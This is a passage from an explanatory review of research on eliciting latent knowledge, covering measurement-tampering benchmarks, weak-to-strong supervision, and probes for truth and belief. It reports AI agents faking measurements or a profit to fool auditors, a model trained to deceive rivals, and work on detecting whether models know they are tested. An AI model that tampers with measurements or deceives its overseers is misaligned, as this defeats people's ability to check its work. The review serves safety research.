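The experiment closest to the SmartVault comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) takes its labels from automatic measurements instead of people. In the simplest of its four datasets, each input is a short Python program with a list called the vault, which initially contains a "Diamond" object. A "protector" and a "robber" each take a few actions. The program then measures how shiny and how hard the contents are, and checks whether the word "Diamond" appears when it prints the vault.

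In one example, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the other two measurements so that they always give the expected result. The robber then takes the diamond. All three measurements still indicate that it is there, so the program is a *fake positive*. In a *real positive*, the measurements give the same results and the diamond is in the vault.

| Dataset | Question | Measurements |
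|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Is the diamond still in the vault? | Shine, hardness, printed contents |
| Stories | Will the AI in the story make its target profit? | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank, and transaction records |
| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | Three features that a rewritten version should have if it does |
| Code | Does a function do what its description asks? | Test cases |

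GPT-4 supplied both the auditor's findings and the "true" outcome of each story, so the truth in that dataset is itself a model's judgement.

Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where they may not. The diamond dataset has 5,000 trusted programs, which use only simple actions, and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 40% are real positives and 10% are fake positives. If a developer labeled the diamond safe whenever all three measurements were positive, one in five of those labels on untrusted programs would be wrong. These mistakes are systematic, because a model can learn to predict the measurements. The small code model used for this dataset predicted them with an AUROC of 0.97.

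Roger and colleagues tested how well each method ranks real positives above fake ones. A reporter that only predicted the measurements would give both kinds the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5. A direct translator and a reporter that simulates the measurements disagree on every fake positive, so the test can distinguish them.

The simplest methods fine-tune a model on the trusted examples alone, or on all the examples with the measurements as labels. Most of the others start with a model that has learned to predict the measurements and train a probe on its activations:

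- Probing for evidence of tampering uses failed attempts. If only some measurements are positive, something has interfered with them. The probe learns to distinguish these programs from trusted ones, in the hope that it will also recognise tampering that fooled all three measurements.
- Dirtiness probing trains a probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives look stranger than real ones.
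- Probing after concept erasure first deletes the direction that separates programs with three positive measurements from the rest. It then trains a probe on the trusted examples, so that the probe has to rely on something else.

On the diamond dataset, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93 and dirtiness probing scored 0.91. These methods never saw a correct label for an untrusted program, so the result is encouraging. The paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained on correct labels. Its results section describes no method as coming close on this dataset, but its summary table and discussion describe some as nearly matching such a probe. A companion post, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, concludes that no method comes close.

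The diamond result may also depend little on what the model learned in pre-training. Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters, so the model could no longer use most of what it had learned about code, and the scores hardly changed. The model had probably learned the relevant patterns from the 25,000 programs.

The other datasets were harder. On the stories and the text properties, probing for evidence of tampering did best but fell well short of a probe trained on correct labels. On the code dataset, no method beat the simplest ones, though even a probe trained on correct labels did poorly. The best method relies on failed tampering that leaves clear evidence, which neither the text properties nor the code dataset contains.

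On the stories, probes trained only on the trusted examples scored well below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate a faked profit as more genuine than a real one, even though all their training labels were correct. ARC had warned that what a reporter learns from correct labels on easy cases might not carry over to hard ones. But a pure human simulator would have scored about 0.5, so these probes had learned something else, which happened to correlate negatively with the truth on these stories.

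One variant of the stories produced something closer to a human simulator. Roger and colleagues added a passage to each story stating whether the auditor would find inconsistencies or evidence of tampering, and probing for evidence of tampering stopped working. They suggest that the probe had learned whether the auditor would find evidence, instead of whether there was any tampering. When they trained a whole model on the same task without first teaching it to predict the measurements, some versions scored 0.90 to 0.95. Learning to predict what the auditor would find apparently made the auditor's view more prominent in the model.

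In all of these experiments, the tampering came from templates and prompts. No AI was learning to avoid the detector, as one might if developers used it in training. The approach also requires several measurements that would be reliable without tampering, and such measurements may not exist for tasks such as judging a research plan.

### Small models as labellers

Collin Burns, first author of the CCS paper, returned to the problem with a team at OpenAI. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), they used a small model, the supervisor, in place of a fallible person. They fine-tuned the supervisor on correct labels, had it label new questions, and fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels.

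They measured success with PGR, as in the quirky-model benchmark, but with different endpoints. The floor is the supervisor's accuracy, so a student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of zero. The ceiling is the large model's accuracy when fine-tuned on correct labels.

The models belong to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pre-train as the smallest.

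| Task | Share of the gap closed by ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when student and supervisor are close in size |
| Which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% |

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, even though they were trained only to match the supervisors' labels. But the result was weakest on preferences between chatbot replies, the task most similar to how developers train assistants.

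For the language datasets, Burns and colleagues found a simple remedy, an extra term in the loss that rewards the student for trusting its own answer:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f,f_w)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f,\hat f)$$

Here $f$ is the student's probability that an answer is correct, $f_w$ is the supervisor's, $\hat f$ is $f$ rounded to 0 or 1, and CE is the cross-entropy loss, which penalizes missing a target. Suppose the supervisor assigns an answer a probability of 0.3 and the student assigns it 0.9. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the student's probability towards 0.3. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student's probability can stay close to 0.9. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

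The extra confidence term strengthens whatever answer the student already leans towards, which helps only if that answer is usually true. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a post by the Redwood team, objects that a model trained on human text may represent what people think more prominently than what is true. Rewarding the student's confidence would then strengthen the human simulator.

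### How much the students copied

A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. Any agreement beyond that must include shared mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that, on all three kinds of task, students often agreed with their supervisors noticeably more than this, so they had copied some of the mistakes.

The copying increased during training. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the language datasets, stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points over training to the end. Nobody could do this in practice, because finding that moment requires the correct answers. A later theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also concludes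 that too much training on a weak supervisor's labels does harm.

These findings fit the theory, which describes where training would end up with unlimited data. More surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. This is likely because a small language model's mistakes, though systematic, follow no pattern that a large one learns easily.

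Burns and colleagues therefore varied the mistakes while holding label accuracy constant. In one set of experiments, they trained linear probes on a model's activations for science questions. The supervisor was a probe that could read only some of the activations, and the student could read all of them, so the student could in principle reproduce all of the supervisor's answers.

| Mistakes in the labels | Result for the student |
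|---|---|
| Random | Much more accurate than the labels |
| Those of the restricted probe | Little better than the supervisor |
| Those of the restricted probe, plus random ones | About as accurate as the supervisor without the random mistakes |

The last row confirms the theory, because training removed the mistakes that the student couldn't predict and kept those it could. In related experiments, fine-tuned language models learned mistakes on the longest questions, which follow an easy pattern, much faster than they learned the mistakes of a small model.

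In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every prompt that gave the supervisor's verdict as an opinion and asked what the student thought. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence term, PGR fell from around 0.8 on the original tasks to 0.046. So when a model can easily tell what its supervisor would say, training on the supervisor's labels produces a reporter that repeats it.

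This result is the strongest evidence in these experiments for ARC's prediction. Like the probes that followed Alice's stated opinion, though, the student only had to read the verdict in the prompt. It is not yet known whether a language model's internal representation of human opinion is as easy to use as a sentence in the prompt.

Burns and colleagues warn that their main results may be too optimistic because of the human simulator. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, but the student models in these experiments weren't pre-trained to predict small models. They suggest checking the results with labels from people who know much less than the model, such as eight-year-olds. Their experiments don't test mistakes shared with pre-training text, because none of them uses labels that repeat popular misconceptions.

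"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also raises the concern that its student models may have read human answers to similar questions in pre-training, which would make the right answers unusually easy to elicit. The paper tests this with image models that learned from pictures without labels. AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, provided the labels for training linear probes on one of these models. The probes reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% for probes trained on correct labels. They therefore closed 41.5% of the gap between AlexNet and the probes trained on correct labels, even though the underlying model had seen no human answers in pre-training.

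Another experiment tested how accurately linear probes could read correct answers from the activations of models trained on flawed labels. Probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on the original models, 78% on models fine-tuned on a weak supervisor's labels, and 82% on models fine-tuned on correct labels. On the weakly supervised models, the probes were more accurate than the models' own answers. Fine-tuning on flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the activations, even though the models repeated some of the supervisor's mistakes. However, the probes needed correct labels to find those answers.

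### A few good labels or many poor ones

A developer can often buy both a few careful labels and many careless ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide a budget between the two. They assumed that a correct label costs \$1 and a label from a small language model costs \$0.10, then fine-tuned Llama-3 8B first on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones. The table gives the best accuracy for each budget, averaged over three datasets of reading and common-sense questions.

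| Budget | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$65 | 100% | 70% | 75% |
| \$257 | 90% | 77% | 77% |
| \$1,025 | 30% | 82% | 84% |
| \$4,097 | 0% | 87% | 88% |

Buying only cheap labels worked best on a small budget, a mixture of cheap and correct labels on a medium one, and only correct labels on a large one. The cheap labels taught the model roughly what the task was, but after a point adding more of them stopped helping, and a smaller number of correct labels helped more.

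The examples in the prompt worked about equally well whether their labels were correct or were cheap ones that contained mistakes. They probably helped by showing the model what kind of question it had to answer. A stronger model, GPT-4o mini, reached 92% on a set of exam questions after fine-tuning on only ten examples. Ten examples can't teach a model the contents of an exam, so it must have known most of the answers already. Mallen and Belrose make the same argument about their other results, and it supports the hope that training can bring out knowledge a model already has.

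But they didn't measure whether the correct labels removed particular mistakes that the cheap ones had introduced. Their cheap labels came from small models, so the mistakes were again hard for larger models to copy. The SmartVault's owner may also be unable to buy correct labels for invisible tampering at any price.

### Describing the evaluator to the model

Another approach is to keep the flawed feedback but tell the model how flawed it is. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of the evaluator to each training prompt. After training, they describe a better evaluator than any the model has encountered. They hope the model already knows what such an evaluator would reward, and they present the method as a way to elicit latent knowledge.

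The first experiment fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on articles with one of four political slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. With ordinary training, 49.8% of the model's responses were even-handed. When each training prompt named the slant and the final prompt asked for an unbiased article, the figure rose to 64.8%. It was 49.4% when the slant descriptions were randomly shuffled, so the extra words alone don't explain the increase.

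The original model, given the same instruction without this training, scored 82.0%, so the method undid a little less than half of the damage done by the slanted articles. Pre-training text also contains plenty of slanted writing, so this study comes closest of these to testing training data whose flaws also appear in pre-training text, though a slant isn't a wrong answer to a factual question. The judge was a language model from the same family as the one that wrote the articles, which may have affected the scores.

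The second experiment has right and wrong answers. Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B judges whether a user has added two single-digit numbers correctly. Rejecting a wrong sum earns a reward of 1, and accepting it earns $s$, the evaluator's "suggestibility". In training, Harris and colleagues drew $s$ from the range 0.5 to 1.5. In the final test, they described the evaluator as having a suggestibility of zero.

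If $s$ is spread evenly over that range, it averages 1, so a model that has no information about $s$ gets the same average reward for accepting a wrong sum as for rejecting it. Accordingly, ordinary training left accuracy at 51.5%, about where it started. With accurate descriptions, accuracy rose to 73.8% on average, and the model accepted 21.6% of wrong sums, down from 47.9%. In six of nine training runs the model learned to respond strongly to the description, but in the other three it kept agreeing with the user. A model of this size can almost certainly add single digits, so the successful runs probably brought out knowledge that its earlier answers hadn't shown.

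However, the evaluators with $s$ below 1 already gave the truth a higher reward. The model could identify these evaluators from their descriptions, and the final test extended a pattern in the training data. The SmartVault's owner has no such evaluator for invisible tampering, because everyone who watches the video is fooled. A model told to satisfy a perfect evaluator might report where the diamond is, or it might give the answer of a very careful person who had watched the same video. Its training would not have penalised the second answer.

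## Whether truth probes follow the facts or someone's beliefs

*The Geometry of Truth* by Marks and Tegmark (2023) is a major source of the claim that language models represent truth along a direction in their activations. They studied three of Meta's LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words, such as the false statement that the Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor".

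Researchers first looked for where a model represents whether a statement is true. They asked the model whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true, and copied in activations from the same prompt about Toronto, one word and one layer at a time. Copying those at the statement's last word and full stop shifted the model's answer towards "TRUE", so the probes read the activations there.

When Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations of the two larger models along the top two principal components, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups. But in the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction from those of the form "x is smaller than y", while in the largest model both separated in the same direction. This may be because smaller models represent something less general than truth, such as how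 closely two things are associated. "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China" contain the same closely associated names, but only the first is true. A probe trained on both kinds of statement can't rely on association, and adding opposites to the training data did improve accuracy on other datasets.

Negation also helps separate truth from likelihood. After "The city of Paris is not in", a language model gives France the highest probability of any country, which makes the statement false. On negated translations, truth and text probability had a correlation of −0.89. Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on such datasets, so the truth probes must have detected something other than likelihood. In the two larger models, truth probes trained only on number comparisons classified Spanish translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy.

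Marks and Tegmark then added a probe's direction to the activations of false statements, to see whether the model would call them true. They measured the effect as a share of the model's normal distinction between true and false statements:

$$\text{effect}=\frac{D_{\text{false, shifted}}-D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}}-D_{\text{false}}}$$

Here $D$ is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". Suppose $D$ is 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the shift raises $D$ for false statements to 0.42. The shift then closes 1.02 of the 1.2 gap, an effect of 1.02/1.2 = 0.85. The difference in means had an effect of 0.85 on the 13-billion-parameter model, while logistic regression on the same statements about cities reached only 0.33. The direction separating likely from unlikely text reached 0.70, although it classified truth poorly. A strong effect on a model's answers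 therefore doesn't prove that a direction represents truth.

These experiments distinguish truth from likely text, but not from common belief. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements are too uncontroversial to separate what is true from what most people, or educated people, believe. In one of their test sets, they used human judgements as the labels and kept only the claims on which the labellers agreed.

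### Negation, "and", "or" and questions

Levinstein and Herrmann found that truth probes often fail on negated statements. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute these failures to the models rather than the probes. They trained four types of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on negated versions of the same statements.

| Model | Topics on which the probes beat chance |
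|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

The trend supports their explanation, but the standard is low because any AUROC above 0.5 counts as success. When they replaced Llama-3.1-8B's weights with random ones, the probes scored 0.50 to 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 on the trained model. So the probes were detecting something the model had learned.

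On Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on single statements also worked on pairs joined with "and" or "or", although "or" was harder on three topics. They could also identify correct answers to exam and trivia questions. In one test, the model gave 20 answers to each trivia question, and 55.3% of the answers were right. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were right. These figures imply that it rejected only about 7% of the right answers, and that about one in five of the answers it rejected was right.

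The probes did about as well when the prompt contained two right and three wrong examples as when it contained five right ones, so they weren't just continuing the pattern. They also worked when the relevant information came from a passage in the prompt. That is useful for checking summaries, but a probe that relies on evidence in the prompt may be wrong when that evidence is misleading, as the SmartVault's video is.

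Bao and colleagues think their probes probably detect an overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs. Handling negation correctly doesn't show which of the two a probe follows, and neither does passing the consistency check in contrast-consistent search.

### Statements on which facts and beliefs differ

To find out whether a probe follows facts or beliefs, an experimenter needs statements on which the two differ. The table shows how three imaginary probes would classify such statements.

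| Kind of statement | Example | Follows the facts | Follows popular belief | Follows expert opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False but widely believed | People use only a tenth of their brains. | false | true | false |
| True but widely doubted | In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday. | true | false | true |
| True but unknown to people | The diamond is in the thief's van. | true | false or unsure | false or unsure |

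Testing a probe on popular misconceptions and on truths that people often doubt can rule out that it simulates an uninformed person. Only tests on facts that no person knows can rule out that it simulates an expert, because even an expert would believe the faked video in the SmartVault example.

A test of whether a probe follows facts or beliefs works best with both misconceptions and true statements that people doubt, since a probe that labeled everything false would get every misconception right. The test also needs ordinary statements on the same subjects for comparison. Misconceptions appear often in text, so a probe that labels them true may only be detecting familiar wording.

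Marks and Tegmark deliberately avoided controversial statements, and Bao and colleagues reused much of their data. Some experiments with contrast-consistent search included popular misconceptions, but the experimenters used the correct answers to help choose the probes' signs.

### Training labels with two readings

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) shows how badly a probe can mislead when its training labels can be interpreted in two ways. The prompt gives Google's Gemma-2-9B a secret, 0 or 1, and then an ally or a rival asks for it. Jayabahu rewarded the model for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite, until it deceived rivals every time.

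The two readings are the secret and the answer that the game calls for. As with Alice and Bob, they match in only one of the two cases, here when an ally asks. When a rival asks, they are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of $a$ for the secret must have an AUROC of $1-a$ for the answer the game calls for.

At the final layer, probes trained only on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret when a rival was asking. The activations still contained the truth, since probes trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on them. At earlier layers, the probes trained only on allies also scored 1.000. This change between layers resembles the drift towards the model's output in the later layers of the quirky models.

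The same reasoning applies to human belief. When statements are uncontroversial, the ones labeled "true" are also the ones widely believed. If a test consisted only of misconceptions and doubted truths, a probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for truth would have an AUROC of 0.9 for popular belief. Jayabahu's remedy is to include cases where the two readings differ, but that requires correct labels, which the SmartVault's owner lacks. The secret also appeared in the prompt, so these probes may have read a stored copy of it instead of a conclusion the model had reached.

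### Models playing people from the past

Beliefs that people have since abandoned provide many cases where someone's belief differs from the facts and the right answer is known. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 characters. Ten were historical figures such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were types such as an Athenian chronicler. For each character, Anthropic's model Claude wrote 120 statements in each of several categories.

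| Category | True today? | Would the character accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Era-believed | no | yes |
| Era-false | no | no |
| Era-true | yes | yes |
| Era-disbelieved | yes | no |
| Modern-true | yes | the character could not have known |

For Darwin, one era-believed statement is that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. The categories include false statements that people of the character's time believed, and true statements that they doubted or didn't know. They include no statements that today's experts are wrong about, because those experts know the answers.

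The truth probe was a logistic regression trained on 1,600 of Marks and Tegmark's statements. It gave average scores of 0.41 to era-true statements, −1.10 to era-believed statements and −0.97 to era-false statements, so claims that people once believed scored no higher than claims they had always rejected.

Sturgeon and colleagues trained a second probe to distinguish era-believed from era-false statements, and it was 95.2% accurate. The cosine similarity between the two probes, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was −0.003. For two random directions, it would typically differ from zero by about 0.023. The activations therefore contained information that separated the two kinds of false statement, but the truth probe made almost no use of it.

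This is good evidence that the truth probe doesn't follow the beliefs of past eras. It is weak evidence about present-day belief, because people today reject both era-believed and era-false statements, so a probe for current opinion would score both low. The second probe may not detect belief either. Under the writing instructions, era-believed statements had to be superseded theories, while era-false statements had to be fabricated claims or errors already debunked at the time. A probe could separate the two sets by content or style.

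The experimenters mainly wanted to find out whether playing a character changes the truth probe's output. They described the character in the prompt, supplied 32 biographical questions and answers, or fine-tuned the model on 300 answers in character. They also used Open Character Training, a more thorough procedure based on a written account of the character's outlook. For comparison, they tested emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general.

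They measured how much each role changed the scores of the character's false beliefs compared with other false statements:

$$\text{gap}=\Delta_{\text{era-believed}}-\Delta_{\text{era-false}}$$

On Llama, the gap was 0.86 with the prompt, 0.93 with fine-tuning, 0.46 with the biographical questions and 0.56 with Open Character Training. Playing a role therefore made the character's false beliefs look truer than other falsehoods, mostly because it lowered their scores less than it lowered those of the other falsehoods. The era-believed statements still did not look true after fine-tuning. They scored 0.43 on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one, only 0.05 higher than before.

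The experimenters also inserted a false claim into the conversation as if the model had said it, then challenged the model or asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama.

| Training | Rise in truth score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning in character | 0.05 | 14% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
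| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because 0.12 is the rise relative to era-false statements and 0.28 comes from claims such as denials of historical atrocities. Still, the fine-tuned models usually withdrew their characters' false beliefs when challenged, often while staying in character, which is consistent with the small change in the truth score.

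One advantage of the prompted characters over the quirky models is that nobody trained Llama to make Darwin's particular mistakes, so it had to infer them from what it had learned about Victorian science. Even so, the truth probe's outputs didn't simply match the character's beliefs.

Other parts of the evidence are weaker. On Llama, biographical facts about the right character produced a gap of 0.88 at layer 30, but facts about other characters produced a gap of 0.67, and encyclopedia facts produced one of roughly 0.35. Most of the 0.88 gap therefore didn't depend on who the character was. On Qwen, however, only facts about the right character produced a positive gap.

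The choice of layer matters too. Sturgeon and colleagues trained the truth probe on plain text. On statements in chat format, it did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30 of Llama but had an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56. They used layer 30 to test whether prompts and ordinary fine-tuning lower the scores of true statements that people of the era disbelieved, so their failure to find an effect is little evidence that none exists. Open Character Training did lower those scores at layer 56 when measured with a retrained probe, though not with the original one, and it made the model deny modern truths much more often.

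Sturgeon and colleagues add that truth probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text, instead of belief. This caveat is particularly relevant to era-believed statements, which are plausible falsehoods. In the probe's favour, its score for a statement helped predict whether the fine-tuned model would defend it. The rate at which the model defended statements rose from about 7% for low-scoring ones to 27% for high-scoring ones, although the correlation was only 0.21.

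### Facts that no person knows

None of these studies tests a probe on something that a model knows but no person does. The nearest experiments use statements that the model doesn't know. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a probe with three outputs: true, false and neither. A statement counts as true if it is probable enough given what the model knows, false if its negation is, and neither otherwise. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) uses both synthetic claims, which represent what a model has never seen, and claims about fictional things. A model may well recognise a word from Dothraki, an invented language, but a claim about it has no real-world truth value.

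A probe that can answer "neither" would suit the test that Burns credited to Beth Barnes, but that test needs questions that only the model can answer. One such question could be whether a theorem is true, if an AI system proved it before any mathematician did. An experimenter could probe the model on the theorem and its negation before anyone saw the proof, and use proof-checking software to establish which was true.

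A disproof of a conjecture that most mathematicians believed would be a much better test than a result they already expected, because expert opinion would differ from the truth. But the model may have found the answer only after long reasoning. Its activations while reading the bare statement might not contain it, so a failed probe would be hard to interpret.

### A character's beliefs and the reader's

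A human simulator needs some representation of what a person believes, separate from what is true. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for one in Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. If Noor doesn't see the swap, "The pitcher contains oat milk" is true according to Noor and false according to an all-knowing observer.

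The experimenters trained separate probes for the observer's view and Noor's view on each attention head, one of the units that make up an attention module. Probes for the observer's view were accurate on many heads. Probes for Noor's view did no better than guessing on most heads, but reached over 80% accuracy on a group of heads in the middle layers.

Zhu and colleagues then added probe directions to the model's activations while it answered questions about such stories. One direction came from a probe trained on all four combinations of the two views, and pointed towards "true for the character, false for the observer". Adding it raised the model's accuracy on characters with false beliefs from 33% to 66%, but lowered its accuracy on characters with true beliefs from 95% to 85%. Adding a direction from the probe for the character's view alone didn't help. This suggests that the model uses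 something related to the difference between the two views.

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found similar signals in a model given videos of a simple grid world. Many of the model's attention heads tracked the character's beliefs. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the representation of the observer's view is fairly stable, while representations of other people's beliefs change with irrelevant details of the prompt.

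Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, examined how a model separates a character's belief from reality. Their prompts state that Anna believes a cup is blue and that it is really red. They searched for small sets of directions that they could copy from one prompt to another to change the answer predictably. One set, which they call the value slot, holds the colour. Copying it changed answers about reality almost as much as answers about Anna's belief, so the slot doesn't record whether the colour is the real one or the one Anna believes.

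Other directions, which Steele and colleagues call routers, are active when the model reaches the question and select which colour it reports. The router for belief and the router for reality are nearly at right angles. Copying a router from one prompt to another changes which view the model reports without carrying over the first prompt's colour. The results held for three families of models with about 7 billion parameters. On this account, reality is one of several frames in which a model can answer, and a truth probe might read whichever frame the prompt activates.

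These experiments show that models can represent a character's false belief separately from the facts of a story. But the story states those facts, so any attentive human reader would share the all-knowing observer's view, which Zhu and colleagues call the model's own belief. To resemble the SmartVault, a story would have to mislead its human readers while giving the model enough evidence to work out what really happened.

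Language models may also not fully separate what is true from what people believe. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that models learn truthfulness partly by grouping writers who tend to be right. In its artificial arithmetic data, different agents interpret the operators differently. Probes were better at predicting whether a model's next answer would be truthful when the training data included a group of generally truthful agents. If language models represent truth as what a reliable writer would say, a truth probe may be detecting expert opinion, and would fail where the experts are mistaken.

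### How much a probe depends on the prompt

If a truth probe read a fixed store of beliefs, irrelevant text in the prompt shouldn't affect it. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested this by placing statements after related ones, such as the claim that the children in a picture are wet after the claim that they are playing in water.

When a prompt labels one claim correct or incorrect and then presents a second claim that the first supports, a probe's output for the second claim should depend on the first. It could reasonably do so in two ways. If the model accepts what the prompt asserts, labelling the first claim incorrect should lower the probability the probe assigns to the second. If the model relies on its own assessment of the first claim, the label shouldn't matter. The probes generally responded to related claims, but unrelated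 claims and strings of random characters often changed their outputs too. The kinds of error varied with the layer, model and data.

Moving the first of two claims along the probe's direction also changed the second claim's position along it, which suggests that the model uses the direction when it draws inferences. Schouten and colleagues left named people out of their data to avoid picking up a character's beliefs, but they acknowledge that they can't easily separate a model's beliefs from commonly held ones.

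The wording used to create a probe can matter even more. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied probes for whether a model can tell it is being tested. Noël wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six to present it as ordinary use, then found a probe direction for each of the 36 pairs by taking the difference between their average activations. Directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while those from different wordings had a similarity of 0.37.

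The choice of wording could even reverse the apparent effect of model size. Across four Qwen models, scores rose with size for 21 of the 36 directions and fell for the other 15. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in the scores. Noël recommends reporting results for many wordings and estimates that a fair comparison between models needs at least nine.

Noël did not test truth probes, although researchers often build them with the same subtraction. They may be less vulnerable to the effect of wording. In Marks and Tegmark's datasets, true and false statements share a template, so subtracting their averages cancels much of that effect. In Noël's experiments, by contrast, the difference in wording created the direction.

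Still, Jayabahu found that prompts strongly affected probes for the secret in Llama-3.1-8B. With one set of instructions, a newly trained probe had an AUROC of 0.080 when a rival asked, while a probe trained under different instructions scored 0.986 on the same activations. Both probes had correctly classified every held-out case in which an ally asked. Retraining a probe for every prompt can therefore make a model seem to lose information that is still present, so it helps that Sturgeon and colleagues checked some of their retrained probes against the original one.

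### When an internal state counts as a belief

Researchers can disagree about whether a direction represents a belief even if they agree on every measurement. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). A belief-like representation should be accurate about things the model is in a position to know. It should be coherent, which means that its degrees of confidence obey the laws of probability and that it also works for combinations of statements. It should be uniform across topics, and the model should use it to produce its behaviour.

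The evidence for truth directions partly meets these standards. Probes are accurate on simple facts, transfer between subjects, and in capable models often work on negated and combined statements. Adding a truth direction changes the model's answers, which is some evidence that the model uses it. The effects of irrelevant context are evidence against coherence. Because a representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, no particular score makes it a belief.

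Experimenters have mostly avoided the philosophical question. Steele and colleagues mention the four criteria but don't say whether their routers meet them. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for a combination of probe scores and behaviour under challenge, in the spirit of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who treated talk of beliefs as a way to predict what a system will do. Schouten and colleagues consider their results valuable regardless of whose beliefs the probes detect.

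For ELK, however, it matters whose beliefs they are. A model could represent expert opinion accurately, coherently and across many subjects, and regularly use it to predict text. That representation could meet all four standards and still indicate that the stolen diamond is in the vault. Testing for accuracy would expose the error only if the experimenter could include questions where the model has information the experts lack.

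## Where probes recover knowledge that a model's answers leave out

ARC is concerned about a model whose answers match what people believe while its activations contain something more accurate. A probe can provide evidence of such a gap only if it recovers information that the answers leave out. If the answers already contain everything the probe can recover, its success shows only that the model knows the subject.

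A fair comparison should test a probe against the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer, as well as the answer it gives. A model that answers "yes" also assigns a probability to "no", and that probability may be higher when "yes" is wrong than when it is right. A probe that is more accurate than the model's answers may therefore have found only information that these probabilities also contain.

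### A model that always answers yes

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) asked small open models whether a conclusion followed from given premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe, tested only on logical structures absent from its training data, had an AUROC of 0.964.

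The model seems to know far more than it tells. But its output also includes a score for each of the two words, and the difference between them is called the margin:

$$m=\text{score}(\text{YES})-\text{score}(\text{NO})$$

If the model must choose between these two words, it answers "YES" whenever $m$ is above zero. Suppose $m$ is 3.4 for a valid conclusion and 2.5 for an invalid one. The model answers "YES" to both, although its scores rank them correctly. With a threshold of 2.93 instead of zero, both answers would be right.

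Comparing the margin with the probe distinguishes two explanations for the probe's advantage. If the margin ranks the conclusions well, the output contains the knowledge and only the threshold is wrong, which Villuri and colleagues call miscalibration. If the probe ranks them well and the margin doesn't, the probe finds knowledge that the output doesn't show. If neither ranks them well, there is no knowledge for a linear probe to find.

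| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
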